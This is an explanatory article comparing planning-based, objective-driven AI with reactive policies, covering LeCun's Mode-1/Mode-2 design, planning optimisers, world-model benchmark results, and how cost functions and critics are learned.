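# Objective-driven AI: choosing actions by optimising a cost at inference time, compared with reactive policies

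## Two ways for a machine to choose an action

An objective-driven AI system predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, scores each predicted outcome, and carries out the action that scores best. The main alternative is a reactive policy, a function learned in training that takes in the current situation and returns an action directly. Many working systems combine the two.

A robot crossing a room illustrates the difference. A wall with a single door divides the room, and the robot has to reach a target on the other side.

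The first way is to give the robot a learned rule. People steer it across the room a few thousand times while a computer records the camera images and every turn of the controls. Training then adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that its output matches the human driver's choice as often as possible. This method is called behaviour cloning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents it as a standard way to learn actions from demonstrations. After training, the robot passes each camera image through the network and moves in the direction the network outputs. At the wall, the network outputs "left, along the wall" because the drivers went that way, without needing to predict where the step leads.

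A robot that plans needs a way to predict where each step leads and a way to score the result. For example, suppose a robot on a grid stands against a wall. Its target is directly opposite on the other side, two squares away, and the door is two squares to the left. At each step the robot can move one square or stay put. The shortest route takes six steps, with two to the left, two across through the doorway and two back to the right. The score at each step is the number of squares between the robot and the target, across plus sideways, ignoring the wall. The door route scores 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 13. Standing still scores 2 at every step, for a total of 12 over the same six steps.

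The robot adds up the scores for each candidate route and takes the route with the lowest total. Over six steps, standing still totals 12 and the door route totals 13, so a robot that looks six steps ahead never leaves the wall, even though six steps would bring it to the target. Over seven steps, standing still totals 14 and the door route still totals 13, so the robot sets off. If the score measured walking distance through the door instead, looking one step ahead would be enough. If the robot wrongly predicted that it could pass through the wall, the plan with the lowest total would run straight into it.

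If the door is moved, the planning robot needs only a corrected prediction of which squares are open, and the same procedure returns a different route. The learned rule keeps producing the old turn unless its training included rooms with the door in other places. Experiments are needed to show how much of this advantage remains when the predictions themselves come from limited data.

### The contrast in exact terms

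The state is the situation at one moment, here the robot's square and the layout of the room. An action is anything the robot can do to change the state. A cost function assigns a number to a state or sequence of states, and lower is better. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, mostly reverse the sign and call the quantity reward. A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts, six or seven in the example. Training is when a system's internal numbers change to fit data, and inference time is when someone uses the trained system.

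A real machine receives observations, such as camera images, rather than the state itself. An encoder turns these observations into a list of numbers called the latent representation. Zhu warns against confusing this representation with the state, which belongs to the environment, and notes that the two need not match one to one. If a robot's camera faces a wall, an encoder that uses only the current image leaves out the door behind the robot, while one that also uses earlier images can include it. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would make future representations trivially easy to predict, but it would be useless for choosing actions.

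Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, set the two procedures side by side in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In what he calls Mode-1, the encoder produces an estimate s₀ of the current state, and a policy A returns the action:

a₀ = A(s₀)

The world model and the cost play no part in the choice. In Mode-2 the machine considers a whole sequence of actions, a₀ to aₙ₋₁, where n is the horizon. The world model predicts the states one after another, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ), and the machine looks for the sequence that makes the total

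F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

as small as possible. It carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from a new observation. The s in these formulas is already an encoder's output, so the machine is comparing imagined latent representations and never the world itself.

Some planners score only the last predicted state. In Zhu's goal-reaching example, the planner minimises the distance between the final latent representation and the goal's. In the divided room, with a horizon of six, switching to this kind of scoring would alone be enough to send the robot through the door.

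Zhu defines a policy as any mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a distribution over actions. A planner also fits this definition, since it takes in a history and outputs an action. A policy is reactive if it chooses an action without predicting or comparing outcomes. A reactive policy does not have to be simple. LeCun's Mode-1 policy, for example, can consult a memory of earlier states.

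A reactive policy also does most of its computation in training and needs one pass through a network at inference time, while a planner has to run its world model many times for each decision. LeCun calls this "onerous". In his design, the agent also has a single world model that can serve only one complex task at a time, whereas several policies can run at the same time. He therefore wants the agent to train policies on the results of its own planning, a form of amortisation.

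### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

"Model-free" and "model-based" describe how a system learns. A model-free method adjusts a policy, or an estimate of future reward, directly from experience, while a model-based method uses a predictive model of the environment at some stage. Neither term specifies how the finished system chooses actions. Zhu describes methods that learn a world model, train a policy inside it, and then use the policy without planning at inference time. The Dreamer systems work this way, whereas their predecessor PlaNet used a similar latent model to plan at every step. So of two model-based systems, one can be reactive and the other can plan, which is the distinction LeCun draws. In classical engineering, a planner can also use equations of motion that its designers wrote by hand, with no learning at all.

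LeCun named Mode-1 and Mode-2 by analogy with Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, the quick, automatic and the slow, effortful ways in which people think. The analogy is loose. Speed does not reliably distinguish the two modes in machines, since a planner with a small model and a short horizon can finish before a very large policy network has produced one output. Kahneman's distinction also does not establish that people who think slowly are minimising a cost over predicted states. LeCun hypothesises that humans have a single configurable world-model engine somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. He also uses "reasoning" more broadly than most readers would expect, to cover any search for values that satisfy a set of constraints.

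Many robots are reactive, and some language systems search for their answers. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, learned their actions from demonstrations. Zhu classes them as direct policies that do not explicitly model how the environment responds. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network rates them and picks the best. LeCun says there that a "pure" language model contains no search and that generating and selecting is a very primitive kind of search. He accepts that these systems search, but he wants the search to take place in an abstract, continuous representation instead of in words.

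### From optimal control to AMI Labs

LeCun traces the planning approach to optimal control, the branch of engineering mathematics that computes the best way to steer a system, and dates the use of predictive models there to the 1950s. The slides for his Brown University lecture, *World Models* (2026), list two forerunners, the optimality principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962. A gradient procedure starts from a trial sequence of actions, calculates how a small change in each would alter the total cost, and shifts them all in the direction that lowers it. It calculates these effects by passing derivatives backwards through the predicted steps. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, does the same through a network's layers, and LeCun formulated it in terms of optimal control in 1988.

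Engineers call the repeated version model-predictive control. The controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first action, measures the result, and plans again. Measuring at each step keeps prediction errors from accumulating unchecked.

Control theory also contains a case in which reacting and planning give the same answer. Zhu recounts the linear quadratic regulator, a problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost grows with the square of both the deviation from a set point and the effort spent. The best possible controller is then

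aₜ = −Kₜsₜ

where Kₜ is a table of numbers that the engineer computes in advance. This is a reactive rule, and no planner can beat it. Reacting is therefore not inferior in principle. The difficulty is that such exact solutions require known and very simple dynamics. For a robot among furniture and people, somebody has to approximate, either by solving the optimisation afresh at every step or by training a network to output something close to its solution.

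LeCun's June 2022 paper applied the control engineers' scheme to learned components. He called it a position paper and claimed no priority for its ideas. In his account, the scheme differs from classical optimal control in that the machine learns its world model and its cost, although he fixes one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, by design. He thought that working out how to build and train world models was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. The label "objective-driven AI" came later. In his 2026 slides, LeCun applies it to the 2022 architecture and explains it as producing actions by search or optimisation to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails.

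By then LeCun had a company to build it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, followed in December, based in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta did not plan to invest, but that the two companies intended to form a partnership that would let LeCun continue his research. On 10 March 2026, AMI Labs announced a $1.03 billion seed round in *Official launch* (2026). Five investors led it jointly, including Cathay Innovation and Jeff Bezos's investment office, and Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures also took part. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, for a business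 less than three months old. The sum is evidence of investors' confidence in LeCun, but it is little evidence of whether the method works.

### The choice as LeCun put it in April 2026

In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun showed a slide headed "Two ways to build an agentic system". System 1 is action prediction, which maps a state to an action without reasoning or any way to imagine the effects. LeCun wrote that agents based on large language models work this way "(or don't work)". System 2 is planning, in which a world model predicts consequences and the system searches for actions that accomplish the task. He wrote that AMI Labs' agents work this way. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said being unable to predict the consequences of an action is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be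 dangerous.

The slide separates the two modes more sharply than the 2022 paper did. In the paper, a single agent used both, planning its way through an unfamiliar task and later transferring the skill to a policy. In 2026 the modes represent competing products, and LeCun chairs the company building one of them.

His classification of language models is also disputable. Zhu points out that they train on text full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. Learning to predict the next word may therefore implicitly teach a model both what to do in a situation and what would happen next. If so, these models can predict outcomes to some extent, but it is still an open question whether they use those predictions to compare options before acting.

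Towards the end, LeCun advised fellow researchers to abandon several established methods, including reinforcement learning, which he wanted them to replace with model-predictive control. According to the slide, they should use reinforcement learning only when planning does not yield the predicted outcome, and then to adjust the world model or the critic, the trained part of the cost that estimates future costs.

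Taken literally, the advice compares a way of training, reinforcement learning, with a way of acting, model-predictive control. In light of LeCun's 2022 argument, it makes more sense as advice against using trial and error in the real world as the main source of behaviour. A policy that learns by trial and error cannot calculate how its cost would have changed had it acted differently, because the action affects the cost through the real world, which cannot be differentiated. The learner has to try variations and observe the results, which is slow and can be dangerous. A differentiable world model lets the machine do the calculation internally. LeCun's example is a car that takes a bend too fast. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down, whereas a person foresees the skid from everyday physics. Some reinforcement learning techniques remain, since LeCun himself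 likens the training of his critic to methods already used in that field.

A machine that uses a world model to reduce the number of trials it needs depends on that model being accurate. Zhu observes that policies trained inside a world model are only as good as its predictions, particularly for courses of action unlike the training data. A planner that searches the same model faces the same risk.

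LeCun also told the audience that guardrail objectives would make such systems safe "by construction", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). In the same article, he admits that "nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning", meaning planning at several levels of detail. His slides use the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, which requires getting to the airport, which in turn requires going down to the street and finding a taxi. In October 2026 researchers at AMI Labs published their own first attempt, H-JEPA. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* describes it as a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it.

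## How a planner finds an action, step by step

Planning at a single level of detail follows a well-established procedure. LeCun divides it into seven steps, which together make up one Mode-2 episode. Planning at several levels is still an open problem.

1. Perceive: the encoder turns the latest observation into s₀, an estimate of the current state, and the system computes and stores the cost of that state.
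2. Propose: the actor, the component that puts forward actions, supplies a trial sequence a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, where n is the horizon.
3. Simulate: the world model predicts the resulting states one after another, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ), so each prediction becomes the input for the next.
4. Evaluate: the cost function scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to F = ΣC(sₜ), with t running from 1 to n.
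5. Improve: the actor changes the sequence so that F goes down. It may have to repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.
6. Act: the system carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. Remember: the system stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic. Then it starts again from step 1.

The agent does not act in the real world until step 6. Most of the computation happens in the loop from step 2 to step 5, and LeCun leaves open which method should be used to improve the action sequence. He also simplifies by having the model predict exactly one next state. In practice, several may be possible because the world is partly random, the observation is incomplete, or the model is imperfect. The model would then have to predict several sequences of states in step 3.

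### A plan worked out by hand

Take a point on a line that starts at 0 and has its goal at 3. An action a moves the point by a, so the whole world model is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ. The horizon is two steps, and the cost is

J = (x₂ − 3)² + 0.5(a₀² + a₁²)

The first part penalises ending up away from the goal. The rest penalises effort, which LeCun leaves out of his formula but control engineers usually include. Staying put has a cost of 9. Two moves of 1.5 reach the goal with a cost of 2.25, all of it for effort. Two moves of 1.2 stop at 2.4 and have a lower total cost of 1.80, with 0.36 for missing the goal and 1.44 for effort.

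No plan is cheaper than that. Since x₂ = a₀ + a₁, the cost depends only on the two actions, and at the minimum a small change in either one makes no difference to it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

2(a₀ + a₁ − 3) + a₀ = 0

2(a₀ + a₁ − 3) + a₁ = 0

The equations differ only in their last term, so a₀ and a₁ must be equal. Writing a for both gives 5a = 6, so a = 1.2. The best plan stops 0.6 short of the goal because covering the remaining distance would increase the effort penalty by more than it would reduce the penalty for missing the goal.

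The point makes its first move, to 1.2, and the planner plans again with a new two-step horizon. The remaining distance is 1.8, so 5a = 2 × 1.8 and the next move is 0.72, compared with 1.2 in the original plan. The move is smaller because the horizon has shifted by one step, which gives the planner two moves instead of one over which to spread the effort. If it had kept the original deadline, with one move left, it would again have chosen 1.2.

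Repeating this calculation shows that every move covers 40% of the remaining distance. The point passes through 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352 and keeps approaching 3, whereas the original plan would have left it at 2.4. The reactive rule a = 0.4(3 − x) produces the same moves without planning. This is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator. When the world model is a neural network, there is usually no such formula, and the planner has to search.

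### Why the planner replans

Suppose the point slips, so that each move covers only half the distance the model predicts. A planner that carries out its whole plan stops at 1.2, although its model predicted 2.4. A planner that measures its position and replans is slightly behind after two moves, at 1.08, because its second move was smaller. But it keeps moving, covering 20% of the remaining distance each time, and after ten moves it is about a third of a unit from the goal, even though its model is still just as wrong.

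Long predictions are also less reliable than short ones, since each step builds on the errors of the one before. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, derive a limit on how fast the error can grow. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a true state, and let Λ be the largest factor by which one prediction step can magnify a difference between two states. In the simplest case, where the model looks only at the current state, the error after n steps is at most

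δ(Λⁿ − 1)/(Λ − 1)

or nδ if Λ is exactly 1. With Λ = 1.5, the error after five steps can be 13 times the one-step error. With Λ = 1 it can be five times. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Replanning from a new observation restarts this growth from zero.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how many failures replanning repairs. It ran two published world models on two navigation tasks, for 600 episodes in total, and allowed the planner up to three plans per episode. The number of episodes that had not reached the goal fell from 179 after the first plan to 33 after the third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where an agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. One of the models went from 23 failures to 19 in 150 episodes.

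Each round of replanning requires a complete new search, so many systems carry out several actions before they plan again.

### Three ways to improve a plan

Gradient descent uses the slope of the cost to adjust the actions. In the example above, both actions start at 0, where the cost is 9. The derivative with respect to each action is −6, so raising either one lowers the cost. With a step size of 0.1, both actions move to 0.6 and the cost falls to 3.6. The next two rounds give 0.9 and 1.05, and each round halves the gap to the optimum of 1.2. When the world model is a neural network, its weights stay fixed and only the actions change.

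Following the gradient is efficient because one backward pass through the predicted steps is enough to work out how to adjust every action in the plan. It works well when small changes in the actions lead to small, steady changes in the cost. LeCun recommends other methods when the cost can jump, for example when a robot's finger may either touch an object or just miss it. Following the gradient can also lead to a local minimum, a plan that every small change makes worse even though a very different plan would be better. The robot in the divided room, for example, can get stuck against the wall opposite its target.

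Over long horizons, gradients can vanish or explode, which *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) lists among the known difficulties of the method. This happens because the first action affects the final cost through every step in between, and each step multiplies the effect. After 25 steps, a factor of 0.8 per step leaves less than half a percent of the effect, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about 95 times larger.

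The cross-entropy method (CEM) does not need slopes. It draws many candidate plans at random, runs each through the world model, keeps the few with the lowest costs, and draws the next batch around their average. Suppose the first batch in the example is (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (0.5, 2) and (−1, 2), with each plan written as (a₀, a₁). Their costs are 9, 2, 2.5, 2.375 and 6.5. The two plans with the lowest costs are (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). Their average, (0.75, 1.5), has a cost of 1.97, which is lower than either of theirs. Later batches are less spread out as the surviving plans become more alike.

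*Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes CEM as treating the world model as a black box. The planner needs only the cost of each plan, so jumps in the cost do no particular harm, and some of the random plans may happen to go through the door. However, CEM can settle on a plan that is not the best. It also becomes harder to use with longer plans or robots with more joints, because the random plans then cover a smaller part of the possibilities.

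Tree search suits problems with a limited list of possible actions, such as moves in a board game. On the grid of the divided room, the robot has five options at each step: four directions and staying put. Seven steps allow 5⁷ = 78,125 sequences, but many begin the same way, and with tree search the planner predicts each shared beginning only once. The door route has a total cost of 13 over seven steps, and no square has a negative score, so the planner can also prune any other route as soon as its running total reaches 13.

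Dynamic programming needs even fewer predictions. If two routes arrive at the same square at the same step, only the one with the lower cost so far can be part of the best plan. On an open grid, this leaves at most 1,155 moves to predict, compared with about 98,000 in the full tree.

These savings are harder to obtain with a learned world model and continuous movements. Two latent representations almost never match exactly, so the planner can rarely merge them. A steering command has no natural list of options. If a planner allows ten values for each of two controls, it has 100 options per step and ten billion sequences over five steps. MuZero, a DeepMind system that played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches a tree with a learned latent model. It also learns which moves are promising and how good a position is likely to turn out, which lets it skip most of the tree.

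### LeWorldModel as a working example

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a system small enough to follow from camera image to action. The system is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it learns to predict the latent representation of the next image rather than the image itself. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each image into a representation of 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million parameters and uses recent representations and an action to predict the next representation.

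The training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next representation. The second pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, which requires them to differ from one another and so stops the encoder from returning the same numbers for every image. Training uses recorded images and actions, without rewards or a task description, and takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. For Push-T, the recordings are 20,000 expert episodes.

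The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The encoder converts this picture into numbers too, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal's. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reproduces the system and traces its failures on distant goals to this distance, not to the predictor.

The planner predicts five steps ahead. Each step covers five actions, so a plan contains 25 actions. In Push-T each action is two numbers, so a plan is a list of 50 numbers. CEM draws 300 such lists, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. One decision can therefore take 9,000 rollouts, or 45,000 runs of the predictor. In the other three test tasks, Maes and colleagues stop after ten rounds, or 3,000 rollouts.

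Comparing the planner's 9,000 rollouts with a single pass of a reactive policy overstates the difference in computation, because the rollouts produce 25 actions and the agent carries out all of them before planning again. A policy that picks one action at a time would need 25 passes to cover the same stretch. The planner still runs a network 1,800 times as often.

A small model can still do this quickly, because a graphics processor can evaluate the 300 candidates of a round in parallel. A full plan of 25 actions takes less than a second. DINO-WM, an earlier world model that uses a large ready-made image encoder called DINOv2, needs about 48 times as long. The small model may be fast enough for some robots, but not for one that has to react to a push within a few hundredths of a second.

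With these settings LeWorldModel solves 96% of its Push-T episodes. Each episode allows 50 actions, so the planner has two attempts. Maes and colleagues then replaced only the optimiser. Plain gradient descent solved 26%. RMSProp and Adam, two versions that adapt the step size for each number in the plan, solved 67% and 84%. On PLDM, an older world model, Adam solved 80% and CEM 78%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

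### Which planner works best

Terver and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Using world models that predict in the representation of a frozen, ready-made encoder, they tested four optimisers: CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam, and a method from the optimisation library Nevergrad, which samples plans as CEM does but narrows its search more slowly. The table below gives the percentage of episodes solved with the study's best world model, using squared distance to the goal as the cost. It omits Adam, whose results are almost identical to those of plain gradient descent.

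| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | 83.9 | 72.7 | 17.7 |
| Wall (two rooms joined by a door) | 78.8 | 35.4 | 1.1 |
| Push-T | 70.2 | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| Metaworld (move a robot arm to a point) | 58.2 | 29.3 | 55.3 |
| Robocasa (put down an object in a simulated kitchen) | 30.7 | 36.9 | 10.5 |

CEM is the best choice overall. Nevergrad leads on Robocasa, but by less than the variation between evaluations, which used only 32 episodes each. Nevergrad's advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas CEM's success depends heavily on its settings.

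Gradient descent almost never solves the Wall task, although the task looks very simple. Terver and colleagues report that the agent typically either runs into the wall and never finds the door, or starts near the edge of the image and gets stuck there in a local minimum. Gradient descent does better at moving an arm to a point, because the arm can usually get closer to its goal with every step. On that task it nearly matches CEM, and with DINO-WM as the world model it outperforms CEM, 62.2% to 44.8%.

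On Push-T, Adam solves 84% of episodes with LeWorldModel but only 9% in the study by Terver and colleagues. The experiments differ in their encoders, their training and whether the agent may replan, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Training can help. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds disturbances to the latent states and actions during training, chosen to be as harmful as possible. According to Terver and colleagues, this smooths the cost landscape that the gradients follow and substantially improves gradient planning on Push-T, PointMaze and Wall.

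Planners can also combine the two methods by sampling plans and then improving the best few with gradient steps. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) tested whether this works better than using the same amount of computation to draw more samples. The test used 52 trained copies of TD-MPC2, a world model for simulated bodies, and counted one gradient calculation as three rollouts. For ten of the copies, an earlier check had shown that gradient steps found plans with a much better predicted score. The combination raised the total reward per episode by an average of 67.8 points on these ten and 0.2 on the other 42.

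The largest gains were on simulated humanoids and dogs, which have the most joints to control, so gradients may be most useful where random sampling struggles. But the check did not reliably predict which further copies would benefit. The combination was also slower, taking 41 milliseconds per decision instead of 8, because gradient steps must run one after another.

### The world model or the search?

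Terver and colleagues also changed the world model one part at a time. The model predicted much better from two images than from one, because a single image does not show speed. Readings of the robot's own position helped consistently. Without them, the Metaworld arm came close to its goal and then wavered around it, because the last small movements hardly change the image. Image encoders from the DINO family did better than video encoders, probably because they separate objects more sharply.

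Other choices depended on the data. Training the predictor on its own output for two steps in a row worked best in simulation, while six steps worked better on recordings of a real robot arm. Larger networks also helped on the real recordings but not in simulation, possibly because nearby states lie relatively closer together in a larger model's representation, which makes it harder for the planner to tell them apart.

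Together these choices raised success on the Wall task from 64.1% with DINO-WM to 78.8%, and on Push-T from 66.0% to 70.2%. The choice of optimiser made a much larger difference on Wall than this 14.7-point gain. Terver and colleagues caution that a model can accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still fail when a planner uses it.

When a planner chooses a poor plan, the search may be at fault. Cai and colleagues distinguish ranking errors, in which the model gives a better score to a plan that turns out worse in reality, from search errors, in which the planner fails to find a plan that the model would have scored better. A better search can fix only search errors.

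Yin and colleagues estimated how common search failures are. They noticed that the usual version of CEM draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so random pushes left and right largely cancel out and most candidate plans jitter around the starting point. In the Push-T training data, by contrast, neighbouring actions are very similar. Yin and colleagues therefore drew one action per block and held it for all five steps, which also cuts a Push-T plan from 50 numbers to 10. They left the world models, the cost and the number of rollouts unchanged.

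The success rate rose in all nine combinations of three world models and three tasks. With the model that Terver and colleagues released, it rose from 64.6% to 78.1% on Push-T and from 75.0% to 90.6% on Wall. Over all 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures could therefore have been avoided without changing the world models, although given the statistical uncertainty, the figure could be as low as 38%.

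Researchers commonly rank world models by how often planning with them succeeds, but the planner also affects that success rate. On Wall, DINO-WM with the usual planner failed in 13 of 150 episodes. Replacing its predictor with that of a newer model, DDP-WM, removed two of those failures, while the better sampling removed 11. Differences of this size between world models can therefore come from the planner alone. Some of the 61 remaining failures may also be search failures, which a still better planner might avoid.

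## What the cost function measures and how it is learned

A planner with an accurate world model and a thorough search will still choose badly if its cost function ranks outcomes wrongly. LeCun's 2022 design combines fixed and learned parts in the cost. Most current systems that plan towards a goal image use a much simpler cost, the distance between two representations. In 2026, several research groups traced failures on distant goals to this simpler cost.

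### The two parts of LeCun's cost

LeCun defines the cost of a state s as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers fix and learning cannot change. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost still to come. Each part is a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

A robot's intrinsic terms might measure the force on its body, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also lists drives such as empathy, which are much harder to write as a formula. A module called the configurator, which prepares the rest of the system for each task, sets the weights u and v.

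Suppose a delivery robot's cost function has one intrinsic term, contact force, and one critic term, the predicted number of steps left. One plan squeezes through a gap and ends with a force of 3 and 4 steps left. The other uses a corridor and ends with no force and 9 steps left. If both weights are 1, the gap plan has a total cost of 7 and the corridor plan 9, so the robot goes through the gap. If the configurator raises the weight on force to 2, the gap plan's cost rises to 10 while the corridor plan's stays at 9, so the robot uses the corridor.

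LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. However, his formula fixes only the individual terms, so a configurator could switch one off by setting its weight to zero. He warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He is more willing to let the configurator adjust the critic, which it can use to direct the agent towards a subgoal. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to split a task into subgoals.

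He prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because an objective takes less work to design than a complete behaviour, and because an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it when conditions change.

### How the critic learns

While the agent plans and acts, it stores triplets in memory: a time τ, the state at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. The states can be real or imagined. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

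‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

LeCun calls this the simplest scenario, and it is too simple for many tasks. For example, the robot that must go round through a door to reach a target six steps away might have an intrinsic cost of 1 on every square except the target, where the cost is 0. With δ = 3, the critic learns the value 1 for every state on the route more than three steps from the target, so it gives no guidance where guidance is most needed.

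LeCun mentions richer versions of the critic that predict a total of future costs. Along the same route, the remaining costs add up to 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This total falls with every step, even the first, which increases the robot's straight-line distance from the target. Control engineers usually add this kind of critic only at the last predicted state, because adding it at every step would count the same future costs several times.

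The critic can also learn from its own estimates. In temporal-difference learning, the training target for a state is the cost of one step plus the critic's current estimate for the next state. This lets the critic combine experience from separate recordings. If one recording runs from the wall to the door and another from the door to the target, the critic can estimate the cost of going from the wall to the target, although no single recording covers that trip.

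Recordings also contain detours. If half the runs from some square took 6 steps and half took 20, a critic trained on squared error would estimate 13, although 6 are enough. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) therefore penalise overestimates far more than underestimates, with weights of 0.97 and 0.03, which would lower the estimate here to just over 6. When outcomes depend partly on chance, this method can underestimate the steps needed, because it treats a lucky run as one the agent can repeat. Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this bias in a similar method in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*.

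### Cost, training loss, reward and utility

A training loss measures how badly a network performs during training, and training lowers it by changing the network's weights. A planning cost measures how bad a predicted outcome is, and the planner lowers it by changing the actions. Maes and colleagues use both in LeWorldModel, but only the planning cost refers to a goal, so a low training loss does not guarantee a useful cost. The two are easy to confuse in the critic, which is trained with a loss and outputs a cost. A critic with no training error can still return a very high cost if it correctly predicts a bad outcome.

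Reward is cost with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, the environment typically supplies a reward after each action, and the agent does not need the formula behind it. But a planner has to score states it has only predicted, so it needs a function it can compute. In reinforcement learning terms, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the reward for one step, and the critic corresponds to a value function, which estimates the total reward to come.

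Utility comes from decision theory, where it represents an agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles. A planner's cost is the number that the planner minimises. It need not represent anybody's preferences, and it may poorly reflect what the designers wanted.

A planner that scores only the predicted end state of each plan makes the same choice whether its cost is a distance or the square of that distance, because both rank the states in the same order. If the planner adds up costs over several steps, their sizes also matter, and squaring the distances can change the choice. For example, a plan with distances of 1 and 5 has a lower total than one with distances of 3 and 4 (6 versus 7), but a higher total when the distances are squared (26 versus 25).

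### Accurate prediction does not settle what is near

Latent distance, the distance between the last predicted representation and the representation of the goal, is a convenient cost because it requires no reward and any image can serve as the goal. It relies on the assumption that states with similar representations are only a few steps apart.

Sommer and Schilling's first theorem shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee this. For example, a robot is on an open floor, with goal A one metre to the east and goal B two metres to the north. One world model represents each position by its distance east and north in metres, so the robot is at (0, 0), A is at (1, 0) and B is at (0, 2). A second model is identical except that it multiplies the first number by ten, which puts A at (10, 0).

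When the robot moves a metre east, the first model adds 1 to the first number and the second model adds 10. Both predict every move perfectly. But A is nearer to the robot in the first model, at a distance of 1 against 2, and B is nearer in the second, at 2 against 10. If the goal is where the robot stands and two plans end at A and B, a planner would choose the plan ending at A with the first model and the plan ending at B with the second.

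The general proof works in the same way. Let E be the encoder and h the predictor, and suppose that h always predicts the next representation exactly. For any invertible matrix A, define

E′(s) = A E(s)

h′(z, a) = A h(A⁻¹z, a)

The new predictor converts a representation back to the old coordinates, predicts the next one, and converts the result to the new coordinates, so it is just as exact as the old predictor. If the two goals do not lie on the same line through the current state, A can be chosen to make either goal look nearer than the other by any factor.

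Sommer and Schilling add that latent distance may still be a good cost in a particular model. The theorem establishes only that researchers cannot judge this from predictive accuracy, so they have to measure how well latent distance works in practice. The theorem also covers only prediction, whereas LeWorldModel has a second training term that pushes the representations towards an equal spread in every direction. If that term succeeded completely, it would rule out stretching the space in one direction. It would not rule out bending the space, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can keep the overall spread and still change which states are close together.

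### Latent distance on the TwoRoom task

Singh measured this on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to move between two rooms joined by a doorway. The main test used a copy of LeWorldModel from an earlier reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). Planning with this copy reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The predictor does not appear to be the problem. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was less than a fifth of that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

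Singh then compared the latent distance between pairs of positions with the true distance between them.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises over the first few dozen units of distance from the goal, levels off at about 80 units, and falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner that starts far from the goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

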